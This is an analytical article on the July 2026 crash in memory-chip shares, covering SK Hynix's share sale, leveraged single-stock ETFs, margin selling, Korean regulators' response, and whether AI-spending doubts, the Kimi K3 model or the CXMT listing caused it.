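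Even if Baker and Wurgler are right, their measure is little help in judging a single sale. It covers all companies over a year, and it falls when companies borrow more. In 2026 the technology giants were also borrowing heavily to pay for data centres, which would hold the measure down. *The Long-Run Performance of Global Equity Offerings* (Foerster and Karolyi, 2000) is more relevant because it looks at individual companies. It studied 333 sales by foreign companies that raised money in the United States and found that the sellers' shares lagged those of comparable companies at home by 8% to 15% over three years. That is a poor result for the buyers, but much less dramatic than the loss SK Hynix's shareholders took in one day.

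SK Hynix also didn't time the sale especially well. Speculation about a US listing began in late 2025, according to Herald Business, and the company announced on 24 March that it had filed for one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[SK hynix ADR Boost] U.S. Listing* (2026). Its shares had never closed above 1,099,000 won by then, so it began the process when they were trading at no more than half the eventual sale price. On 24 June, within days of the peak, its board fixed the size of the offering, which was then expected to raise $29.4 billion. The share price fell before the sale, reducing that sum by almost $3 billion. The high price in June may well have encouraged the board to go ahead, but managers who could see the peak coming would have sold sooner.

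### The memory cycle

Fear of a peak was especially strong in the memory-chip industry because of how its booms end. High profits during a shortage lead every maker to start building a new factory, which takes years to finish. SK Hynix, for example, began work on its first plant at Yongin in February 2025 and expected to open the first clean room there in early 2027. Several makers' new capacity can therefore arrive at about the same time, possibly after demand has weakened. Prices then collapse, but makers have reason to keep producing even at prices that don't cover the cost of their factories, because they have already spent most of that money.

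SK Hynix's accounts show both extremes within three years. In 2023 it sold 32.8 trillion won of chips that had cost 33.3 trillion won to make, and after other expenses it lost 9.1 trillion won. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it sold 52.6 trillion won of chips that had cost 10.9 trillion won to make. Its revenue had tripled from a year earlier, while the cost of making the chips had risen 45%.

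SK Hynix's share price moved well ahead of these results. The shares roughly halved from a 2021 high of 148,500 won to a 2022 low of 75,000 won, before the big loss of 2023. They then rose during 2023 from 75,600 won to as much as 141,500 won, while the company was losing money. Shareholders who waited for bad results before selling would have sold near the bottom, so investors in memory-chip makers look for early signs of a peak and may react to one as indirect as a share sale.

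But early signs are often wrong. In September 2024 Morgan Stanley predicted weak demand and a glut of HBM in a report called "Winter Looms", and cut its price target for SK Hynix from 260,000 won to 120,000 won. The shares fell 6.1% on 19 September. SK Hynix then announced record profits, and Morgan Stanley revised parts of its report several times, according to The Korea Times (2025). The shares never closed near 120,000 won, and by June 2026 they cost 24 times that.

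### Would the new money help to cause a glut?

SK Hynix planned to spend another 45.5 trillion won on the Yongin plant and a packaging plant at Cheongju by 2030, and 11.9 trillion won on lithography machines by the end of 2027. The share sale raised about 40 trillion won, enough to cover about 70% of the total, so in that sense the money does pay directly for new supply.

The sale probably made little difference to how much SK Hynix would build. Construction at Yongin had been under way for over a year, and the company's first-quarter profit was about 40 trillion won, roughly as much as the sale raised. Morningstar's *SK Hynix* called the sale "a token contribution to capacity investments". SK Hynix, Samsung and the Korean government had also announced a new chipmaking hub that would cost 800 trillion won, twenty times the proceeds. That plan seems to have worried investors more. On 13 July,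 Korean shares fell further after President Lee Jae Myung repeated that the government would help speed up the construction of chip factories.

If SK Hynix could have paid for its plants out of profits, Hayes's explanation for the sale is more plausible, because a company that doesn't need money has less reason to sell shares unless the price is good. A more innocent explanation is that SK Hynix was preparing for a downturn. It warned in its prospectus that it has little room to cut spending in a downturn without falling behind its competitors, so it ought to build up cash in good years, when investors are willing to provide it.

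Whether a glut was coming depended largely on supply and demand in 2027. Yu expected new factories to ease the shortage in 2027 and 2028 and push prices down. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters that 2027 would bring the industry's most severe shortage yet, and that demand would exceed the company's capacity well into the next decade. His company had just sold $26.5 billion of shares, so his forecast should count for less than Yu's. But Phil Blancato, who runs Ladenburg Thalmann Asset Management, also expected demand to last into late 2027 or early 2028, and attributed the fall partly to profit-taking.

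Long-term supply contracts are a better reason for confidence than either man's forecast. Kim at Mirae Asset cited them as a reason to expect steady profits, and they reduce the risk that a new factory will stand idle. But they can also limit profits during a shortage if they fix the price. A headline linked from 赵's article on the conversion limit connected the ADR's fall on 13 July with this concern.

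Most of the analysts quoted that week stayed positive about memory chips. Dan Coatsworth of the investment platform AJ Bell said on the day of the listing that the rally "might have just taken a breath rather than peaked", and Cheng (2026) found in *SK Hynix shines on Wall Street* that analysts were still optimistic about the longer-term cycle after Monday's fall. Korea's chip exports in the first ten days of July were 193% higher than a year earlier. Mirae Asset forecast operating profit of 299 trillion won for SK Hynix in 2026 and 449 trillion won in 2027. At Monday's close the company was worth about three times its forecast 2027 profit, so investors either did not believe the forecast or expected profits to fall steeply afterwards.

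## How did the fall spread to Seoul and other Asian and emerging markets?

South Korean shares had been falling since late June, but the worst losses came in the last week of July. The KOSPI fell 10.84% on Tuesday 28 July and 5.98% on Wednesday 29 July, or 16.2% over the two days. In New York, the American chip index had fallen 2.23% on the Monday. The KOSPI's fall on Tuesday was nearly five times as large, probably because two memory makers made up so much of the index and because so many people had bought their shares with borrowed money.

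### From Tuesday to Friday

On Tuesday the KOSPI opened 5.26% lower. By midday it was down 10.5% (ABC News, *South Korea’s Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling*, 2026), and it closed at 6,023.63 (Lee, *'Black Tuesday'*, 2026).

On Wednesday, the index rose as much as 3.4% after SK Hynix announced record profits before the market opened. It began falling about an hour and a half into the session and at its lowest was 12.63% below Tuesday's close, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026). That low was 22% below Monday's close. The index then recovered just over half of the day's loss and closed at 5,663.24.

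On Thursday the KOSPI lost an early gain of 5% and closed at 5,593.56, its lowest close of the sell-off, according to *KOSPI ‘Closes Lower Again’… Fails to Reclaim ‘6,000-point’ and ‘700-point’ Levels* (Park, 2026). That was 39% below its record close of 22 June. On Friday it rose 17.91%, its largest one-day gain ever. The previous record was 11.95%, set in October 2008, according to Money Today's *End of the July Nightmare, Will August Smile?* (2026).

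The table shows all four days. Investors' net purchases are in trillions of won, and a minus sign means they sold more than they bought.

| | 28 July | 29 July | 30 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | −10.84% | −5.98% | −1.23% | +17.91% |
| SK Hynix | −14.65% | −9.61% | −5.64% | +29.95% |
| Samsung Electronics | −13.39% | −5.23% | −0.7% | +26.81% |
| Foreign investors | −4.98 | −0.76 | +1.34 | +7.22 |
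| Retail investors | +4.32 | −2.93 | −1.43 | −8.25 |
| Institutions | +0.64 | +3.61 | +0.07 | +1.18 |
| Won per dollar | 1,462.5 | 1,446.7 | 1,437.4 | 1,424.0 |

The World Socialist Web Site dated the two companies' big falls to Monday, but Korean reports published on the day show that they happened on Tuesday.

Friday's rally did not quite recover the earlier losses, although *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* (Lee, 2026) reported that it had. SK Hynix's three daily falls add up to 29.9% but compound to a loss of 27.2%, which it would take a 37% rise to reverse. Compared with Monday's close, SK Hynix ended the week down about 5% and the KOSPI down 2.4%, while Samsung was up about 3%.

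The KOSPI lost 22% in July, its third-worst month on record. If the month had ended on Thursday, the loss would have been 34%, the worst ever.

### How the exchange stops trading

The Korea Exchange has two ways to pause trading when prices move sharply. The milder one, the "sidecar", suspends program trading (computerized orders for baskets of shares) for five minutes. It applies when futures on the main index have risen or fallen 5% for at least a minute, so the exchange also used one during Friday's rally. Tuesday's sidecar was the 22nd of 2026 to be triggered by a fall.

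A circuit breaker halts all trading for 20 minutes if the KOSPI stays more than 8% below the previous day's close for over a minute. The exchange then collects orders for ten minutes and fills them all at a single price. The same happens at 15%, and at 20% the market shuts for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

Tuesday's halt, at 10:14 on 28 July, was the exchange's seventh of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The eighth followed at 12:32 on Wednesday. There had already been two halts that month. One came on 7 July, after Samsung published record preliminary earnings, according to Financial News' *KOSPI's 'Black Tuesday'... Samsung Electronics Falls 4.9% Despite Record-Breaking Earnings* (2026). The other came on 13 July, when SK Hynix fell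 15% and the KOSPI 8.95%, according to TechNews' *韓股槓桿 ETF 重挫，金融界籲加強投資人保護機制* (2026). Kosdaq, the market for smaller companies, also halted on both 28 and 29 July, the first time the two markets had halted together on consecutive days.

Because the thresholds reset each morning, the 22% loss between Monday's close and Wednesday's low never triggered the later stages. The halts also do not seem to have calmed investors, as the index kept falling on both days once trading resumed. A halt gives investors time to think or to find cash for their brokers, but expecting one also gives them a reason to sell early.

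### Two companies, half an index

Samsung and SK Hynix made up roughly half of the index, so a 14% fall in both would lower it by about 7%, even if no other share price changed.

This accounts for about two-thirds of Tuesday's fall. The other half of the index accounts for the remaining 3.8 percentage points, so its shares must have fallen 7% to 8% on average. The Kosdaq, which contains neither company, fell 7.72%. The same calculation for Wednesday implies a fall of 4% to 5% for the rest of the KOSPI, which is consistent with falls of 4.3% for the battery maker LG Energy Solution, 4.5% for Samsung Biologics and 2.9% for Hyundai Motor.

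Concentration explains much of Seoul's fall on Tuesday, but the market would have fallen sharply even without its two largest companies. American investors that day were moving out of chip stocks and into other shares, while investors in Korea were selling nearly everything, as people tend to do when they need cash.

### How a twofold fund has to trade

On 27 May 2026, fourteen leveraged ETFs began trading in Seoul, each aiming to return twice the daily move of either Samsung or SK Hynix shares. Two inverse funds, which gain when the share falls, started trading the same day. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, gives an example of how leveraged funds work. A twofold fund with $100 of assets arranges $200 of exposure, partly by holding shares and partly through contracts with banks. If the share falls 1%, the fund loses $2 and has $98 left. It now needs only $196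 of exposure but has $198, so it sells $2.

The general rule takes three steps. Let *A* be the fund's assets, *L* its multiple and *r* the share's return that day.

- The fund starts the day with exposure *LA*, which the move in the share price turns into *LA*(1 + *r*).
- Its assets become *A*(1 + *Lr*), so it needs exposure of *LA*(1 + *Lr*).
- It trades the difference, *LA*(1 + *Lr*) − *LA*(1 + *r*) = *L*(*L* − 1) × *A* × *r*.

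For a twofold fund, *L*(*L* − 1) is 2, so a fund with 10 trillion won of assets must sell 2 trillion won of shares after a 10% fall and buy 2 trillion won after a 10% rise. For an inverse twofold fund, *L* is −2 and the factor is 6. Because this factor is also positive, inverse funds sell after a fall too, and they sell three times as much as twofold funds of the same size.

The funds' managers have no choice in this, and everyone can work out in advance roughly what they will do. Their orders also tend to come at the end of the day. Before the funds existed, the closing auction accounted for 6.6% of trading in SK Hynix and 5.3% in Samsung on days when those shares moved more than 10%. From June it averaged 9.1% and 8.9%, according to DB Securities research in Financial News' *The Appropriate Size of Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs Is 550 Billion Won* (2026). (The sums of money in the English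 version, including the one in the title, look ten times too small, but the percentages don't depend on them.)

The daily reset also hurts investors who hold the funds through large swings. From Monday's close to Friday's, Samsung's shares gained about 3%, but a fund that exactly doubled each day's return would have lost about 1%. SK Hynix's shares lost 5% over the same four sessions, and an equivalent fund would have lost 19%.

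### How much of the selling came from the funds?

The single-stock funds held 17.6 trillion won at their peak and 9.92 trillion won after the fall in chip shares, according to ANI's *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). If they held about 10 trillion won on Monday evening, a 14% fall on Tuesday would have required them to sell about 2.8 trillion won of the two shares. Foreign investors sold a net 4.98 trillion won of shares across the whole KOSPI that day.

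The best-known estimate covers all Korean leveraged funds, including those that follow whole indices. According to the broker XTB, Goldman Sachs estimated in June that a 5% market move would force these funds to trade about $4.7 billion, or roughly 13% of an average day's turnover. The formula gives nearly the same figure. Goldman put the funds' assets at $40 billion, so twofold funds would have to trade 2 × 40 × 0.05 = $4 billion, and a few inverse funds among them would account for the rest.

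Tuesday's fall was a little more than twice as large, so the funds would have had to sell shares worth about 28% of a day's turnover if they were still as big as in June. But the single-stock funds had shrunk by 44% from their peak. If the others had shrunk by as much, the figure would be about 16%. Mirae Asset Securities counted only 41 trillion won, or about $28 billion, in Korean leveraged funds, according to Edaily, which would make it nearer 11%. So the funds probably had to sell shares worth between a tenth and a sixth of a normal day's trading, regardless of price.

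The funds' own turnover made up around 40% of all KOSPI trading on peak days, according to AMRO. This is a weaker measure of their effect, because most of that turnover must have been people trading the funds among themselves. On 20 July, an inverse fund on SK Hynix changed hands more than 19 times over, according to Financial News (2026).

There is also good evidence that the funds were not the main cause. They trade mostly near the close, but nearly all of the KOSPI's fall on Tuesday came by midday. On Wednesday the index rose later in the session, when the funds should have been selling. AMRO raises the possibility that faster traders sold early because they knew the funds' orders were coming, but assessing that effect would require knowing how much of the morning's selling came from those traders.

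The funds also buy shares when new money comes in. Between 16 June and 15 July, investors put a net 7.3 trillion won into the sixteen products (김, 2026, *반토막 난 '삼전닉스' 레버리지⋯한 달간 7兆 흡수*). Nearly all of it went into twofold funds that bet on a rise, where each won invested becomes two won of exposure. That is about 14 trillion won of buying, probably more than double what falling prices forced the funds to sell over that month. Until mid-July, then, the funds were more likely supporting the two shares' prices than pushing them down. But this support leaves more leverage in the market, and it ends when small investors run out of money or lose their nerve.

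AMRO finds the general evidence on leveraged funds mixed, but thinks that a fund tied to a single share can add to that share's swings, and to the index's if the share is large enough. That seems right for Seoul, where the funds deepened the week's losses and then added to Friday's rebound. After a 28% rise, twofold funds with 10 trillion won would have had to buy 5.6 trillion won of shares.

### Loans, foreign investors and the won

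Many Koreans had also borrowed to buy shares directly. Margin loans, which brokers make against the shares, totalled 28.8 trillion won on the main market on 9 July, up 1 trillion won from a month earlier, according to Financial News (2026). That is well above the peak size of the single-stock funds.

Suppose an investor puts up 10 million won, borrows another 10 million and buys SK Hynix shares. After a 27% fall, such as the one between Monday and Thursday, the shares are worth 14.6 million won, and only 4.6 million of that is the investor's own money. To protect its loan, the broker demands more money, which is known as a margin call. If the investor doesn't pay, the broker sells the shares at whatever price it can get. That lowers the share price further and brings other investors who borrowed closer to margin calls.

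The trading figures fit this account. On Tuesday retail investors bought 4.32 trillion won of shares, nearly as much as foreigners sold. On Wednesday retail investors sold 2.93 trillion won. Foreigners had almost stopped selling by then, so the second day's fall came mainly from domestic selling. Hunter, Wee and Lee reported in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records* that brokers were forcibly closing losing positions and that trading volumes were light, so a fairly small amount of selling may have moved prices a long way. They put the loss in market value since the peak at up to $2.18 trillion.

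Retail investors had put about 78 trillion won into the KOSPI in May and June, according to *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026). Some of their debts would not appear in the margin figures. One 40-year-old investor, for example, had borrowed 50 million won against an apartment to trade shares.

Professional investors were in trouble too. Money Today reported that Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund run by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, had held AI and chip shares with fourfold leverage. As prices fell, it faced margin calls, and Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, reportedly took over most of its portfolio. Two analysts at KB Securities thought the transfer helped cause Friday's rebound, because traders no longer feared that the fund would dump its holdings. JPMorgan's Mixo Das estimated the same day that leveraged ETFs had effectively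 finished selling and that hedge funds had cut their leverage by about 90%.

The won strengthened every day that week, by about 3% in total. This was odd, because foreigners who sell Korean shares and take the money home must exchange won for dollars, which should weaken the won. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the currency collapsed along with share prices. Foreign investors do not seem to have been pulling their money out of Korea this time. Many may have kept their won there, and they were already buying shares again on Thursday, when the index was at its low.

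### Record profits, falling shares

SK Hynix made an operating profit of 60.5 trillion won in the second quarter, about six and a half times as much as a year earlier, on revenue of 79.3 trillion won (SK hynix, 2026). Analysts had expected profit of 64.0 trillion won and revenue of 83.9 trillion won (Song and Choi, 2026, *SK Hanik’s 2Q Operating Profit Exceeds 60 Trillion*), so the company missed both forecasts by about 5%.

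Ansari and Kyal (2026), in *SK Hynix postQ*, found that two other lines in the accounts, net income and free cash flow, comfortably beat forecasts. Net income, at 93.9 trillion won, was larger than revenue. That is possible only with big gains from outside the ordinary business, so investors were probably right not to get excited about it.

The conference call that morning seems to have done more harm than the figures. SK Hynix raised its planned capital spending to the high 40 trillion won range, at least $31 billion. It gave few details of any payments to shareholders or of its long-term supply contracts, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026). It had signed such contracts with about ten customers, but investors wanted to know the prices fixed in them. The shares fell nearly 20% at one point.

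The complaint about shareholder returns was reasonable. SK Hynix had 88 trillion won in cash even before the proceeds of its July share sale. Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q2 2026 earnings summary* lists a fixed dividend of 1,500 won a share, which is about 0.1% of Wednesday's closing price. Three months later the company announced plans to return around 100 trillion won to shareholders.

The KOSPI had its worst day before SK Hynix reported its results, so a 5% shortfall and a conference call that gave little detail can't explain the whole week's fall.

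Samsung's results on Thursday had no obvious flaw. Operating profit was 89.5 trillion won, more than 19 times the figure of a year earlier (Kim, 2026, *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit*; the article mistakenly gives SK Hynix's operating profit as its revenue). The chip division earned 89.2 trillion won, while the mobile and networks business lost 0.7 trillion won, mainly because components had become so expensive (Samsung, 2026). In effect, the memory boom that raised chip profits also hurt the phone business. The company expected the memory shortage to worsen in 2027 and had signed long-term contracts with five large data-centre customers.

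This pleased investors for an hour or two on Thursday, and then the KOSPI gave up its 5% gain. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, took the reversal as a sign that people were waiting for any rise to sell and recoup some of their losses. The component maker Samsung Electro-Mechanics fell 14.58% that day, according to Money Today, and on Friday it rose by the 30% daily limit. The outlook for its profits is unlikely to have changed that much in either direction.

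Friday's recovery began in New York, where strong cloud results from Microsoft and Amazon lifted Micron 18% and Sandisk 26% overnight, according to *KOSPI Soars 17% in a ‘Rocket-Like’ Rally… Largest Single-Day Gain on Record* (Park, 2026). Retail investors took advantage of the rally to sell a record 8.25 trillion won of shares, mostly to foreigners.

### What the Korean authorities did

The government had approved the single-stock funds itself. Similar funds on Korean shares had been available in Hong Kong from 2025, and Korean investors were buying them there. The Financial Services Commission, which regulates Korea's markets, explained in *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) that it had decided it would be safer to have this business in Korea. The Korean funds opened less than four weeks before the peak.

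On 16 July the commission suspended new listings and banned firms from advertising the existing funds. It also announced that buyers would need a deposit of 30 million won instead of 10 million, and three hours of training instead of two. It later moved the start date for the higher deposit from early August to 31 July.

Officials changed their tone during the crash. On Tuesday the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, suggested capping the funds at 20% of a person's investments. On Wednesday Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol apologised in parliament for introducing them without enough thought. He met the central bank governor and the heads of the financial regulators that night. The ministry then promised limits on individual holdings, higher trading costs and compulsory practice trading, and said it would prepare a legal basis for emergency measures to stabilise the market.

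The higher deposit reduced trading in the funds. Turnover fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July, the day before the rule took effect, to 0.7 trillion won on 11 August, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). Investors also withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won from the funds between 4 and 10 August. The 16 July announcement alone had evidently not driven them away.

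These rules make the funds smaller, which reduces their forced orders in proportion, but the funds still trade the same way and sell after every fall. AMRO suggests spreading the orders over a longer period instead of placing them at the close. It also warns that strict rules could push investors back to less regulated funds abroad. The commission had anticipated this and applied the deposit to overseas single-stock funds as well.

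A higher deposit discourages people from putting new money into the funds, and in the first half of July new money had offset the forced selling. If the higher deposit had taken effect a few days earlier, in the middle of the crash, it might well have made the crash worse.

### Tokyo, Taipei and the emerging markets

In Japan, shares in Kioxia, which makes flash memory and had briefly been the country's most valuable company, fell more than 18% on Tuesday and another 13.9% on Wednesday, nearly 30% in all. The Nikkei 225, Tokyo's main index, dropped about 4% on Tuesday, to almost 15% below its June record, and another 2.81% on Wednesday.

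The clearest sign of forced selling in Tokyo was that some unpopular shares rose. Jon Withaar, a portfolio manager at Pictet Asset Management, pointed to strong gains in Nintendo and Sony, which had been deeply out of favour. News about AI or memory chips would hardly explain Nintendo's rise. Hedge funds often borrow and sell shares they dislike, and use the proceeds to help pay for shares they like. When they have to reduce risk quickly, they buy back the shares they borrowed and sell the ones they own, so unpopular shares rise and popular ones fall.

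Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, was down 3.9% at midday on Tuesday and lost 4.65% on Wednesday. TSMC fell 3.5% on Wednesday, less than the index, while its smaller competitor UMC fell 9.7%. Seoul fell about twice as far as Taiwan over the two days, although investors in both countries had the same worries about AI spending. Taiwan depends on chips at least as much as Korea does, but its largest company, TSMC, makes processors to order and is much less exposed to the price of memory.

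The selling was much weaker by the time it reached Europe, where ASML fell only 2.9% in Amsterdam on Tuesday. New York and Seoul then fell in turn because of the time difference. The American chip index fell again on Tuesday after Seoul had closed, and *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (Lee, 2026) cited that fall as part of the background to Wednesday's losses in Korea. The recovery on Thursday and Friday also passed from one market to the other.

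Investors in emerging-market funds were heavily exposed to South Korea and Taiwan, perhaps without realising it. Most of these funds follow MSCI's emerging-market index, which includes both countries. Together they made up about a third of the index at the end of 2025 (Taiwan around 20%, Korea around 13%). Korea's share must have been larger by July, since its market had risen much faster than most. Even at 13%, a 16% fall in Korean shares over two days would have taken about 2% off the index. Funds that follow FTSE Russell's emerging-market indices avoided the Korean part of the loss, because FTSE Russell classes Korea as a developed market.

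China, the largest emerging market, fell only slightly. The Shanghai Composite was down 1% at midday on Tuesday and Hong Kong's Hang Seng 0.1%, and on Wednesday the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, fell 0.53%. This may be partly because one of the worries in Seoul was competition from CXMT, a Chinese memory maker whose shares had risen 466% on their Shanghai debut that Monday. Australia, a developed market with few chip companies, was up 0.6% on Tuesday.

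## What caused the selling?

No single piece of news explains the July sell-off. The chip index had already lost about 14% from its June record before any of the events commentators most often blamed. Profit-taking after an extraordinary quarter best explains how the fall began, though partly because the other proposed causes came too late to have started it. Doubts about AI spending probably prolonged the fall from mid-July, and borrowed money made it much worse at the end of the month.

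| Date | Event | Chip index at the previous close, compared with its record |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | TSMC publishes its results; Moonshot AI releases the Kimi K3 model | about 14% lower |
| 26 July | News breaks of Nvidia's talks over an OpenAI data centre | about 20% lower |
| 27 July | The Chinese memory maker CXMT starts trading in Shanghai | about 20% lower |

These levels are estimates from rounded figures, but an error of two or three points would make little difference. The index was about 30% below the record at its lowest close, so nearly half the fall came before 16 July and roughly two-thirds before 26 July. On 13 July BNN Bloomberg was already reporting that investors were worried about high valuations and how long the AI capex boom would last.

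### Doubt about returns on AI spending

If AI services earn too little, the hyperscalers may cut their budgets. BofA Securities expected global spending on cloud and AI infrastructure to approach $1.5 trillion by 2027, a rise of 40% to 50% in a year, and chip companies' share prices depended on similar growth. Even if spending stayed level, the profit forecasts behind those prices would be far too high.

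Most analysts expected spending to remain high, according to BNN Bloomberg, but investors worried about what would happen if it didn't.

TSMC's results on 16 July became the standard example. Revenue, profit and earnings per share all beat expectations, according to Li's *TSMC 2Q26 profit surges 77% to a record on AI demand* (2026). Net profit was NT$706.6 billion, 13% more than analysts had forecast, according to 券商中国's *台积电直线大跳水，刚刚发布，猛增超77%* (2026). The company raised its 2026 forecasts for revenue growth from 30% to 40% and for capex from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Its US-listed shares still fell more than 5% at one point in premarket trading.

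Constantin (2026), in *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue*, took the fall as a sign that investors no longer accepted the case for AI spending on faith. They had been watching TSMC's capex plan to see how confident the company was about demand. The larger plan was a sign of confidence, and the chairman, C. C. Wei, predicted very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether it would fluctuate on the way. But higher capex can also be bad news for shareholders, because the company spends the money now and the new factories may open after demand has weakened.

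The share prices only partly support Constantin's reading. TSMC's US shares closed 2.3% lower that Thursday, while the chip companies in the S&P 500 fell 4.3%. A company whose results frighten investors usually falls further than the rest of its industry. TSMC had also just added about $8 billion to its spending plans, much of which would presumably go on machinery, yet the equipment maker Applied Materials was down 4.6% the next afternoon. Investors who believed the plan and only disliked its cost would have sold TSMC and bought Applied Materials. They sold both, so either they doubted that demand would last or they were getting out of all chip shares.

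Which stocks investors sold should have depended on what they doubted. Investors who thought the hyperscalers would keep spending and waste the money should have sold the hyperscalers. Those who expected the hyperscalers to cut back should have sold chipmakers and perhaps bought the hyperscalers, which would have more cash left. On 28 July the chip index lost 4.49% while Microsoft and Alphabet rose, which suggests investors feared a cutback. But on 16 July Alphabet fell 4%, about as much as the chipmakers, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026).

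The most direct test came at the end of July, when Microsoft and Amazon published strong cloud results and reaffirmed plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Microsoft's shares and the chip index jumped on 30 July. By 4 August, SOXX had risen enough to recover about two-fifths of the index's losses since June.

The fall in chip shares ended as good news arrived about cloud revenue and AI budgets, which is the best evidence that doubts about them had been holding the shares down. But around that time, the hedge fund Situational Awareness had handed most of its portfolio to Citadel, which removed the threat of a large forced sale. Prices alone can't show how much each contributed. Even if the good news ended the fall, doubts about spending may not have started it.

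### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Some outlets gave the date as 17 July, when markets in Asia reacted.

K3 nearly matched the best American models of the time. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5, compared with 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for Sol.

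K3's price got more attention. Developers charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a word or less. K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output and Fable 5 cost $50, according to 中财网's *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026). Moonshot also promised to publish K3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone with enough hardware could then run K3 without paying Moonshot for each token.

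K3 was cheap only compared with the leading American models. Particle.news' *Moonshot Releases Open-Source Kimi‑K2.7‑Code as Low‑Cost Coding Model* reports that Moonshot had charged $4 per million output tokens for an earlier model, and NeuronFeed described K3's price as premium. At launch, K3 also ran only at its highest reasoning effort, which tends to use a lot of tokens, so the saving per task was probably smaller than the saving per token.

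The simplest argument that K3 was bad for chipmakers is that Chinese developers design their models to need less computing, partly because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. If customers switch to these models, they need fewer chips for the same work. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the example of the delivery company DoorDash, which uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones.

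K3 could also hurt chipmakers by reducing AI companies' profits. The World Socialist Web Site argued that the American companies are spending on the assumption that they will keep a large enough lead to charge monopoly prices. A rival that charges less than a third as much limits those prices, even if few customers switch. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have less money for data centres.

On the other hand, cheaper AI may increase the demand for chips. If each task takes a third as much computing as before, chip demand still rises if people run more than three times as many tasks. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal, because people found so many more uses for them. The same could happen with AI, though nobody knew in July how much more of it people would use at K3's price.

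K3's low price is also weak evidence that it needs little computing, since Moonshot may have accepted a thinner profit margin. The model's hardware needs should not worry companies that sell memory. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as its predecessor, and storing them at four bits each takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI processors. The company said that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing into ability, but it seems to have used the gain to build a much bigger model rather than to save on chips.

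Lango (2026), in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, noted that Moonshot ran short of processors soon after it released K3, and argued that cheap models might strengthen demand for chips. The shortage suggests that K3 attracted users faster than Moonshot could serve them. But Moonshot is a Chinese company subject to export controls, so it can run short of processors even when other countries have plenty.

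Most of the companies that fell furthest on Friday 17 July were not American chipmakers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that competes directly with Moonshot, lost nearly 30% in Hong Kong, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company with a large stake in OpenAI, lost 9%. According to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading platform IG, said that estimates of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion. These falls fit the idea that K3 threatened other AI developers.

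TSMC fell 7% on Friday. Taipei trading had closed on Thursday before the company published its results, so Friday was local investors' first chance to respond to them, to K3 and to Thursday's fall in New York. No one can say which of the three mattered most.

In New York, Nvidia was down only 1.4% on Friday afternoon, and Micron and Sandisk were up. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% in a day. If investors had expected K3 to reduce demand for processors, Nvidia should have been among the biggest losers again. The chip index lost about 10% over the week: about 3 points before Thursday, 4 on Thursday and 3 on Friday. K3 may have caused part of the losses on Thursday and Friday, but it cannot have caused the earlier ones.

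### CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT, was a more direct threat to SK Hynix and Samsung. It makes DRAM, and the money from its share sale could pay for factories that would add to the world's supply. The sale raised more than 66 billion yuan, or nearly $10 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 531 pct in record-breaking debut* (2026). On 27 July, the first day of trading, the shares closed 466% above their issue price. That made CXMT the most valuable company on the mainland Chinese market, worth 3.28 trillion yuan, according to Ma and Tao's *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO* (2026).

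Lee reported that analysts in Seoul blamed the debut for some of the KOSPI's fall the next day. One of them, Kang Jin-hyuk of Shinhan Securities, said investors were worrying again about the AI investment cycle and China's growing strength in memory chips.

But CXMT's debut contained little news. Investors already knew how much the company had raised, so the surprise on Monday was the share price. A high price does help CXMT compete, because it can raise more money for factories from each new share it sells. However, the Seoul market was open for another five hours after CXMT began trading, and the crash didn't come until Tuesday, after New York had fallen again.

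CXMT's share price also doesn't fit well with fears of a memory glut. The company expected a profit of 50 billion to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. If it earned as much again in the second half, investors were paying about 31 times its annual profit, whereas SK Hynix had traded at about 6 times expected profit earlier in the month. A glut would hurt CXMT too, so investors in Shanghai evidently either didn't expect one or were too excited about the listing to worry about it.

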